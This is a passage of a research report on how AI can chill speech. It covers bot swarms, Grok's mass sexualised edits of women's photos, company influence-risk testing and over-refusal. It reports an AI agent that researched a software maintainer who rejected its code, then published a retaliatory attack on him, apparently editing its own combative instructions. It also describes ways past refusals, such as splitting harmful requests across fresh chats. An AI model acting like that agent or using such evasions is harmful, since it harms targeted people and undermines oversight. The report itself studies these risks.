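The gap in willingness to publish between people who saw a high figure and people who saw a low one doesn't show which figure caused it. Morales and Samahita ran a further round that included people who saw no figure. Those who saw the high figure were 4.5 points more willing to publish than this group, though the difference was not statistically significant. If that estimate is roughly right, the high figure caused most of the gap by encouraging people to publish, and the low figure deterred few. The experiment is therefore better evidence that making dissent look common can protect speech than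 that an attacker should make dissenters look rare instead of threatening them.

The defence would be to show people that many others are speaking. For instance, a platform could display how many people had commented on a controversial subject that day. The count would have to be accurate and exclude bots, or a swarm could inflate it.

Publicity about harassment could undermine this defence. In the experiment, the high figure made people more willing to speak only if they had not read the warning about backlash. Groups that defend journalists might therefore do better to report how many people carried on after an attack, if many did.

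A general warning about bots could also backfire. It should make a fake majority less intimidating, but it gives people a reason to distrust everyone. If particular accounts were labeled, readers would at least know which ones to discount. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. They admit that a swarm could abuse the feedback these tools collect by reporting its opponents as bots. The Chinese operators did much the same when they filed false complaints with X.

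Platforms could also check that each account belongs to a real person, but this might silence the people who most need protection. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite evidence that opponents of Egypt's government tried to avoid retaliation by using accounts without personal details and deleting posts that called for protest. The researchers recommend letting people prove that they are human while still posting under a pseudonym. That seems the best compromise, provided the government cannot get the records that link pseudonyms to people.

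### When a fake majority also persuades

A fake majority silences people by misleading them about what others think, so it belongs partly to each threat model. The same posts can also persuade some readers while silencing others. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, so an undecided reader may adopt the view that seems most popular. An opponent may keep her opinion but stop expressing it. Her silence then helps to persuade undecided readers, who see fewer arguments against the apparent majority.

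The effect can also reach people who never see the posts. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they included many of the journalists, officials and teachers who shape national debate. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that these people could mistake a fake online consensus for national opinion and repeat it on the radio and in conversation, to listeners who could not inspect the accounts behind it.

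Removing the bots would not necessarily undo the damage. Suppose 100 people regularly discuss a local issue, 50 on each side, and 20 bots join one side. That side now accounts for 70 of the 120 voices, or 58%. If 15 of its opponents fall silent, its share rises to 67%. If the platform then deletes every bot but those 15 people stay silent, 50 real people remain on one side and 35 on the other. The side the bots joined still has 59% of the voices, slightly more than when the bots first arrived.

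Most persuasion studies could miss an effect like this, because they measure only what people think about the issue. A better study would also record what people believe others think and whether they are willing to state their own views. Morales and Samahita asked about all three. Researchers could adapt their design to test a swarm by showing participants a discussion in which AI personas wrote some of the comments, then asking the participants for permission to publish their views.

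## Attacks by individuals and by an autonomous agent

Swarms are still mostly a forecast, but attacking a named person already takes very little effort. In January 2026, users of X used the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women into sexualised images on a huge scale, often by typing a single sentence. In February, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected code it had submitted. No government seems to have been behind either incident, and it is unclear whether anyone involved wanted to silence anybody.

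### One sentence under a photograph

Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes the chatbot Grok, which X users can tag in a public thread to get a public answer. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok. Users could reply to a woman's photo with a prompt such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported both prompts.

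*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how an attacker who wanted to make and spread such a picture used to have to find a tool, get a photo, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, one reply did all of this. If the woman had posted the photo herself, the result could appear directly below it, where her followers could see it.

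Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine.

Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of these images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. That scales up to about 3 million of 4.6 million images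 over a slightly longer period. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

The Center's total is higher partly because it included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. In a third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. This suggests that roughly 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the newspaper's estimate.

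The scale is therefore fairly well established. But the counts are based on what the pictures looked like, and they don't show how many depicted a real woman who had not agreed. They also don't show how many different women were affected, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular woman's photo would be altered.

### What X changed

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January, Grok's account had posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards" and that fixes were under way. The account belongs to a chatbot, so the post is weak evidence of what anyone at xAI had decided. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and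 colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app or website.

Fontana and colleagues checked whether Grok was still generating sexualised images of real people. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed about 50,000 in which it had generated an image. A vision model flagged possible cases, and a person reviewed every one. They confirmed 1,526 conversations, or 3% of those analysed, in which someone had explicitly asked for such an image and Grok had complied. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

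This is far below the January percentages, though the definition was also narrower. Only 5% of the confirmed cases involved a specific request for swimwear, while 54% involved a change into some kind of sexualised outfit, including bunny suits, latex and bikinis. Users seem to have moved on to requests not named in the new rule. Nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so banning them might have made a noticeable difference.

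Regulators have moved much more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January and can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In February, Ofcom said that the law limited its power over standalone chatbots and that the case did not include xAI, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports. By 14 October, Ofcom had set aside the child-protection part of the case and was still gathering evidence on illegal content. The European Commission opened its own investigation early in the year, and several countries banned Grok.

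### Did women post less?

None of these studies measured whether women posted less, removed photographs or left X. The public evidence on how targets reacted is testimony, and some of it suggests that not all of them went silent. On 5 January, one woman replied to a sexualised image of herself with "Immediately delete this". Fontana and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which victims of image-based sexual abuse described isolation and a break with their former social lives. Those interviews are good evidence of serious harm, but they took place years before Grok's image editing and don't measure how much the victims posted.

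X's overall traffic can't show whether some of the women in the images left the site. Its head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but people who came to make or view the images could easily have offset any such departures.

When Fontana and colleagues went back to collect the pictures, those in 1,436 conversations were no longer available because users had deleted them or X had removed them. Some may be photographs that women took down to protect themselves, and others may be images that X's moderators caught, but the researchers could not tell which.

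A proper test would match women whose photos Grok had altered with women who had posted similar photos in the same week that were not altered, then count both groups' posts and pictures over the following months. X has the records to do this, but outsiders would find it difficult. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on sexualised AI images.

Such a test should count photographs separately from opinions. A woman can often lower her risk of political abuse by avoiding certain topics, but that does little to protect her from someone who is only looking for a picture. She would be safer if she made her account private or stopped posting photos of herself. Women might then remain in the debate but be less visible in it, which a count of political posts would miss.

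### An agent and a software volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of his first post about the incident. AI-written contributions had been overwhelming the volunteers, so the project required every new submission to involve a person who understood the code.

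On 10 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change meant to make some operations faster. The account belonged to an AI agent that used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer with little supervision. Shambaugh rejected the change. He had set the task aside for inexperienced human programmers to learn from.

The agent then searched his record of contributions and published a blog post with his name in the title, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It linked to the post under the closed request. A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and describes everything from the code submission onwards as happening within two hours. Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

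The charge of hypocrisy was based on the project having accepted a 25% speed improvement from Shambaugh but not the agent's 36% improvement. But the agent's submission, *PR #31132*, took the 36% figure from the task description, and Shambaugh had written that description and run the tests himself. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who wrote the code.

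The agent soon posted an apology, which began "I crossed a line". The attack stayed online.

### What the operator did

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told the agent to blog about its work and usually answered its questions with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent switched between models from several providers, so no single AI company could see everything it was doing.

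The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said their only response afterwards was to tell the agent to "act more professional". One line of the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts this denial as written, but the rest of the statement suggests that a "not" is missing.

A text file set the agent's personality. It included "Don't stand down" and an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". It also included "Don't be an asshole", and it had no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

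Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These figures are judgements rather than calculations. His best evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very likely that software wrote and uploaded the post. It is much weaker evidence of who had the idea, since an operator could have typed "hit back" in a couple of seconds.

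There is also general reason for caution about whether the agent acted on its own. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that Moltbook, a social network for agents like this one, contained a great deal of human activity posing as AI. For Shambaugh, the post was equally public whether a human or an AI was behind it.

### Why Shambaugh kept talking

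The attack did not silence him. He spent hours that day drafting a reply and later published three more posts. He also asked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to keep the agent's account as a public record, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account then became inactive.

He thinks he was unusually well prepared. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files and frozen his credit reports, and he had time to respond. He also knew he was dealing with an AI agent, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. This lowered H, the harm he expected, in the rule for deciding whether to speak. His case is a real example of the objection that machine-made anger may frighten people less once they recognise it.

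Other people may have more to lose. In a passage quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, Shambaugh asked how many people would pay to stop an agent from exposing an affair, or from sending their family a false accusation with a fake picture attached.

Shambaugh nevertheless called the attack effective, because about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Most of these appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his. This is his own informal count, and not every commenter was human. One commenter on his blog identified itself as another OpenClaw agent.

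If his impression is right, the attack worked by persuasion, since it could damage his reputation only if readers believed it. That also made a reply worth writing, whereas a woman whose followers already know that a nude picture of her is fake gains much less from saying so.

The reply did not give him full control of the story. The technology site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Nobody there seems to have meant him any harm, and the site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

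It is unknown whether the incident changed how other maintainers behave. A maintainer who wants to avoid a public dispute could accept a weak contribution, or reject it without giving a reason. GitHub's records are public, so researchers could compare how maintainers explained their rejections of AI-written code before and after 11 February.

The clearest report of withdrawal is a comment under one of Shambaugh's posts. A reader using the name Miss Kitty wrote that a stalker had sent 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had deleted a social media page as a result. Her story is plausible and close to what the deterrence model predicts, but it is a single anonymous comment that nobody has checked.

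### Chilling without intent

The rule for deciding whether to speak does not depend on the attacker's motive. A woman who thinks that strangers may well use AI to undress her in a holiday photo has the same reason not to post it whether they are hostile, aroused or bored. Libel law can likewise chill true statements, even though its purpose is to protect reputations.

Many of the people who used Grok this way probably wanted a sexual picture or a laugh. The agent apparently published its post to get its code accepted, and its operator may have had no aim. The usual deterrence threat model assumes someone who wants to silence a view. These incidents add people with other aims and people who leave software running unsupervised.

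An attacker's motive affects what a target can do about an attack. If the attacker wants a dissident to be silent, the attacker has a reason to stop once the dissident gives up, so the dissident may at least be left in peace. But if the attacker wants pictures of a woman, she gains nothing by no longer giving her opinions while her photos are still public. With a goal-directed agent, the people at risk are those who block its goal, such as reviewers and moderators, whose work consists largely of rejecting what others submit.

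### What an attack costs now

| | Grok images | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | One typed sentence, free at first and later behind a subscription | A few short messages to an agent that was already running, plus an unknown bill for the models |
| Targets | Unknown number of people; at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days | One |
| What AI did | Made and posted each image at a user's request | Researched the target, wrote the attack and published it, probably without an order to do so |
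| Evidence on silence | Testimony about harm, but no measurements of posting | The target spoke out; nobody has measured the effect on other maintainers |

The drop in effort is clearest for sexual images. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos. The forum hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At its January rate, Grok posted 43,000 sexualised images of women about every five hours. Still images are much easier to make than videos, but the forum had needed years and skilled contributors to reach its total.

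Cheaper tools have also led attackers to target less well-known people. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. They classed all of these as AI-made depictions of real people, including every video, after checking 200 videos by hand and finding that over 98% were AI-made. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. Some of that difference arises because the earlier studies drew heavily on Mr. Deepfakes, which only allowed depictions of celebrities. The program that sorted the targets was also wrong 12% of the time in a small test. But Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, so their non-celebrities were ordinary people. In the AI Forensics sample, only 6% of Grok's images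 depicted public figures.

X's restrictions don't affect the 4chan board, where most of the material came from open models that people can run themselves. The law may not easily curb it either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study of three forums where people make such images, which found that a new US regulation had not reduced activity there. A small core of producers fulfils many of the requests, and the busiest made 780 items. Making the images still takes some skill, but the person who picks the target only has to supply a photo and ask.

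Shambaugh's case is a single data point on written attacks. Digging through a stranger's record and writing a long denunciation used to take an evening, and a person needed a grudge to do it. Shambaugh fears that one person with a hundred agents could now do this to thousands of people. If that happens, readers may learn to ignore such posts, which would protect later victims more than early ones.

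Responding to an attack has not become similarly easy for targets. Shambaugh spent longer drafting his answer than the agent had spent on the attack. Victims of fake images also depend on the platform to remove them. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images got them taken down quickly. A woman who took the original photo herself may therefore have more success with a copyright complaint than with a report of abuse. Governments have misused the same kind of complaint against activists.

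## How AI companies assess influence risks before release

Before the largest AI companies release a new model, they test what it could help people do. They follow published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities to test for and how the company responds if it finds them. Where these frameworks deal with influence, they mostly treat it as persuasion. Companies also test for harassment, mainly by checking whether a model refuses abusive requests. None of the frameworks compared here limits how much a model may help someone silence a critic.

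### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, rating each from "low" to "critical". By April 2025 its recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category that month. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its list of risks that need more research doesn't include persuasion either.

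OpenAI's main reason for not tracking persuasion was that its framework covers only severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-made content, and that it would rely on its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought the company might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

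Silencing would fail the severity test even more clearly, since a campaign that drives ten reporters out of their jobs causes no deaths. It would do better on novelty, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at the same scale or cost, and AI changes both for harassment. A high bar is defensible in a document about catastrophes, but it leaves damage to public debate, whether by persuasion or deterrence, to other policies.

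### Harmful manipulation in European law

A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks it lists. OpenAI wrote the document to show how it complies with new laws, and says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, as its chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks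 to fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that they have to write scenarios for how each risk could develop.

The Code requires a company to assess manipulation. The company could also choose to assess silencing as an additional risk, because freedom of expression is a fundamental right in the EU.

OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation begins with the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which could cover frightening people into silence. But the definition has little practical effect, because OpenAI sets capability tiers for the other three risks and none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand.

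The same well-written paragraph can serve a charity or a propagandist, and a company may only be able to tell which by watching how people use its model. But a company can watch only models that run on its own servers. When people run open-weight models on their own machines, testing before release is the developer's last chance to find a problem. The Chinese teams that harassed dissidents claimed to run models this way.

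### Thresholds at Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur over the course of people's interactions with the model and be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

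This describes persuasion. A journalist who receives machine-written threats has not been interacting with a model, and she may stop writing without changing her beliefs about anything except her safety.

Anthropic keeps its manipulation thresholds in a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for regulators, and uses a separate policy for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the thresholds in some detail. (A system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model. Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards.)

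| Document | How it treats manipulation | Result that matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Leaves it out | None |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Lists it as a systemic risk | No tiers |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | One exploratory level | An "alert threshold", a warning that a model may soon reach the level |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Two tiers | Tier 1: the model can automate over half the infrastructure steps of a sophisticated campaign. Tier 2: it can run a deceptive campaign with under 10% human oversight, build trust with targets and change their beliefs over the long term without their knowledge |
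| EU Code of Practice | One of four risks that companies must always assess | The company judges the risk unacceptable and must reduce it |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) also lists manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses. Three months earlier, users were using Grok to make millions of sexualised pictures of women. A manipulation test would not have caught this, because the pictures did harm without persuading anyone.

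### How a persuasion test works

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Axios that the company's new manipulation tests would include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later outlined the method. Researchers recruit people and record their attitude to a question, then randomly assign each person to a model with explicit steering, a model with non-explicit steering, or a baseline without AI. Afterwards they measure the attitude again, give participants a chance to act on it, survey them about the experience, and debrief them.

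The effect is the difference between the two groups' changes, as in the study of insulted Wikipedia editors. If support for a policy rises from 40 to 52 points among people who talk to the model and from 40 to 42 in the baseline group, the effect is 10 points.

Google DeepMind measures both efficacy (how well a model changes people's minds) and propensity (how readily it uses manipulative tactics). A company could train a model to have lower propensity while its efficacy stayed high, and someone who removed that training would have access to the model's full ability to change minds.

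The published outline includes no follow-up after the debriefing. A test like this measures the effect at its peak, and academic experiments have found that most of it fades within months. A follow-up would be awkward to add, because once participants learn that a machine was used to try to manipulate them, their responses no longer reliably show how uninformed people would respond.

If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the full level and draws up a response plan. A model that reaches the level needs additional safeguards, and the company must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before releasing it. The framework gives no number for "substantially", so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 12.9-point shift that AI produced in the British experiments would count. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier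 Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review of the latest version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This problem seems most serious where the threshold is this vague.

### A campaign against simulated voters

In its main test, Anthropic gives the model simulated social media platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results, and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulation bans some accounts and limits how fast others can post, to test whether the model adapts. The model has to inflame social divisions in one scenario and reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate in the other. The second scenario is a kind of deterrence test, though the model is trying to deter voters rather than speakers.

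Anthropic ran the test on a variant with reduced safety training to learn what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Each score is the median of eight attempts at the hardest setting.

| Variant with reduced safety training | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
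| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The model's score was close to the test's maximum, so the test no longer separates capable models from more capable ones. Claude also simulated the voters, and their trust in an account is weak evidence that real voters would trust it.

Both points are sound, but they also mean that the test could not have given a clear "yes", whatever the model did. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic did not do that here, although the released versions refused both tasks, which lowers the risk considerably. It is developing a more realistic test. It released a successor in November, and the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the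 new system card also has a section on influence campaigns.

### Refusing one bad request at a time

Tests for abuse usually start with a single message. A tester might ask for fifty insults to send to a named reporter, and a grader would check whether the model's answer helped with the request. Anthropic runs such tests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without added instructions, and 99.53% of the time on Claude's website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions.

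The model gave some help with roughly one harmful request in 19 in its bare form, which outside developers can build on, and one in 213 on the website. Neither figure reflects the effect of the monitoring that Anthropic adds in normal use. Anthropic's graders were also strict, and the model did worse than Opus 5 mostly because of its answers about illegal drugs. The published average covers all 16 areas and has no separate score for harassment, so readers can't tell from it how readily the model writes abuse.

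A separate test gives agents that operate a computer 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, the spread of harmful content and "scaled abuse". Without further safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. These tasks are closer to the attack on Scott Shambaugh, in which an agent researched its target and published the result. But the test still measures whether a model refuses a task that is plainly harmful from the start, and the agent that attacked Shambaugh was not given a plainly harmful task at first.

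### Requests that each look harmless

Someone who wants to wear down a local reporter could ask a model to summarise her last hundred articles, put her public posts in date order, and list the colleagues and relatives she mentions. On other days he could ask it to make a complaint to her editor sound more formal, translate some comments, and fix a script that posts on a schedule. A biographer, a rival newspaper or a public relations firm might ask for any of these things. Only the whole series of requests shows what he is doing, and he can write the threats himself without the model.

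Something similar happened in the Chinese operation, where ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi and was mostly useful for editing status reports.

Anthropic has begun to test for such cases. Its September card introduces 16 influence scenarios, each with ten conversations in which another model plays a user who gradually reveals his intentions. The listed subjects include profiling dissidents and activists. Many requests look like ordinary office work, such as sorting posts, editing copy or debugging code. Graders count partial help as harmful even if the model stops before the end.

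This is the nearest thing to a deterrence test in the current system cards, and its reviewers found that the model showed both good and bad judgement. In one conversation, it helped with ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but would not write the posting schedule or the invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. In others, it helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. Without the website's instructions and other safeguards, the model also did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance, the area that matters most to someone being profiled. Those additions narrowed such gaps.

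A model can reveal useful information while refusing a request. In Anthropic's election tests, a user kept asking for a list of invented supporters. The model kept declining, but in refusing, it described how someone could put such a list together.

These test conversations leave out users who open a new chat for every request. Each test case is a single conversation, so the model can always see the earlier messages. Anthropic's cybersecurity testing has gone further. In ten sessions, outside testers tried to get parts of a working attack from Fable 5.1 without revealing the target or the purpose. Six sessions produced nothing that worked. In the other four, the testers succeeded only with help from a weaker model, which in three cases assembled the attack from generic or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for harassment, where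 the pieces are much easier to assemble.

### What a deterrence test could measure

A company could build a test for chilling effects from existing methods. OpenAI tests whether a model could assist with biological weapons by dividing the work into five stages, from the idea to the weapon's release, and checking how much the model helps at each. Testers could do the same for a harassment campaign against a journalist whose identity, family, employer and ten years of posts are all invented.

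The most important result would be the cost saved:

share of work saved = 1 − (hours with the model ÷ hours without it).

In this invented example, the model refuses every request to write abuse.

| Step | Hours by hand | Hours with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting her posts and details about her life | 15 | 1.5 |
| Finding material to use against her | 10 | 1 |
| Writing the abuse | 5 | 5 |
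| Running accounts and filing complaints | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 8.5 |

This model would get a perfect score for abuse on the refusal test, yet it saves the attacker 79% of his time, so he could target almost five people in the time it used to take to target one. That raises p, the chance of attack in the rule for deciding whether to speak, for everyone in the reporter's position.

The comparison needs a sensible baseline. Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps with other kinds of misuse compared with a world without generative AI. Using the same baseline for harassment would show the total effect of AI on it. A company deciding whether to release another model would also want to compare it with the open models that attackers already have. The two figures could differ widely, and a company that published only the smaller one would make its model look safer than generative AI as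 a whole.

Testers should also record when the model stops helping. They could send the same series of requests in one conversation, in separate conversations, and in separate conversations with a memory of earlier ones. If the model refuses the seventh request in a single chat but completes all of them in fresh chats, its judgement is good, but an attacker can easily get round it by starting new chats. Detecting this requires looking for patterns across an account, which is part of monitoring after release.

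### Why nobody can run the whole experiment

None of this would show that the campaign silences anyone. To test that, researchers would have to harass real people and see who stopped talking. Persuasion experiments also try to change people, but a debriefing can correct a false claim about housing policy quite well. After harassment, a debriefing can't undo someone's earlier decision not to publish an article, and it may not remove the fear. Friends and colleagues could also see the abuse without having consented to the study.

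Informed consent also makes an experiment safer but less realistic, because a volunteer who knows that the threats are fake has little reason to fear them. Shambaugh was similarly less afraid once he knew he was dealing with a machine. Simulated targets don't solve this problem, because if Claude's imitation of a voter is poor evidence about trust, its imitation of a frightened exile is surely worse evidence about fear.

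Companies can still test how much a model helps. They test for biological risk without releasing a pathogen, and OpenAI describes its biological tests as measuring proxies for the real capability. To measure the effect on people, companies could add a milder measure to the persuasion tests they already run. When participants get their chance to act, researchers could invite them to publish a comment on the topic, then compare how many accept in each group. This would at least show whether a conversation with a model makes people less willing to speak, which an attitude scale can miss.

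### When a refusal silences the user

The strongest objection to stricter refusals is that they may themselves suppress speech. Satire is often cruel about a named person. A complaint about an official has to describe what she did. A residents' group that sends a mayor fifty letters is doing what citizens are supposed to do. A model that treats all of this as possible harassment would protect powerful people from criticism.

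Suppose a company gets 100,000 requests to gather information about public figures, and 100 of them come from harassers. A filter that catches 90% of the harassers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 90 requests from harassers and 999 from other people. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to avoid blocking more legitimate requests than abusive ones when abuse is rare and looks like ordinary research.

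Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, worries that governments will push companies in this direction. He describes how Google's open model Gemma invented defamatory stories about US Senator Marsha Blackburn and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained at a Senate hearing that language models sometimes "hallucinate" false information, Blackburn responded that the company needed to "shut it down". Google disabled consumer access to the model the next day. Mchangama also objects to Dutch regulators' public criticism of chatbots whose voting advice leaned towards parties at the political extremes.

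The Gemma case is less one-sided than he makes it sound. False stories about a named person are a familiar way to drive someone out of public life, and a senator has as much interest as anyone in stopping them. But most people can't get a model withdrawn in a day by complaining, and a company that reacts so quickly to a senator may start avoiding anything that might annoy the next one. That chilling effect on the company would then extend to its users.

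Anthropic's figures are the best available evidence against the claim that safe models refuse too much. Across the same 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 refused none of the legitimate requests on sensitive subjects when it had no added instructions, and 0.34% of them on the website. It refused 2.1% of a separate set of political prompts, also without added instructions, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also tries to have its models help with the legitimate part of a request. When a user wanted a scene for a novel about a deceptive phone call to voters, the model wrote the scene but left out the call's script, which would have worked just as well on real voters.

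These results suggest that over-refusal is now rare for single questions. They don't cover long conversations in which a user collects evidence against a named official, where a model trained to become suspicious as context accumulates would be most likely to over-refuse.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it pointed to its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Read literally, the ban would stop a tenants' association from using those tools to draft a leaflet about a rent law. A rule that broad reduces the risk of AI-generated propaganda, but it also withholds help with lawful political speech, and this hurts people who can afford a copywriter the least.

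A deterrence test could measure this drawback alongside the benefit. For every hostile campaign, testers would write a legitimate one with nearly the same requests. For example, a harasser and a residents' group would both ask for a timeline of a mayor's statements and a batch of complaints, but only the harasser would also ask for the name of her children's school, a set of false names, or fabricated evidence of wrongdoing. The test would identify models that refuse both campaigns, and so are just avoiding criticism of officials, as well as models that help with both and do nothing to stop an attacker.

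If a company judged requests by whether they involve false identities, fabricated evidence or intrusion into private life, rather than by how harsh they are, it would allow most satire and complaints. It would also miss some harassment, such as daily messages to a reporter's employer from a man with a grudge who uses his own name and says nothing false.

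## How AI companies monitor and report influence operations

A harasser who splits his work into harmless-looking requests can get past most of companies' pre-release tests, so companies also look for misuse by people already using their models. OpenAI's investigators can often show what an operation wrote and where the text appeared, but they find it much harder to show how it affected the people it attacked. The scale they use to rate impact does not require them to investigate those effects.

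### From a suspicious account to a public report

Some investigations start with a tip. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a tip from Meta had led it to a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles about African politics. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a tip from WhatsApp.

Investigators then look for accounts that belong to the same operation. One group wrote emails on behalf of a Hong Kong consulting firm, but its members prompted ChatGPT in the simplified characters used in mainland China and mostly worked during mainland business hours. Many innocent people have one of these habits, so investigators need to find several.

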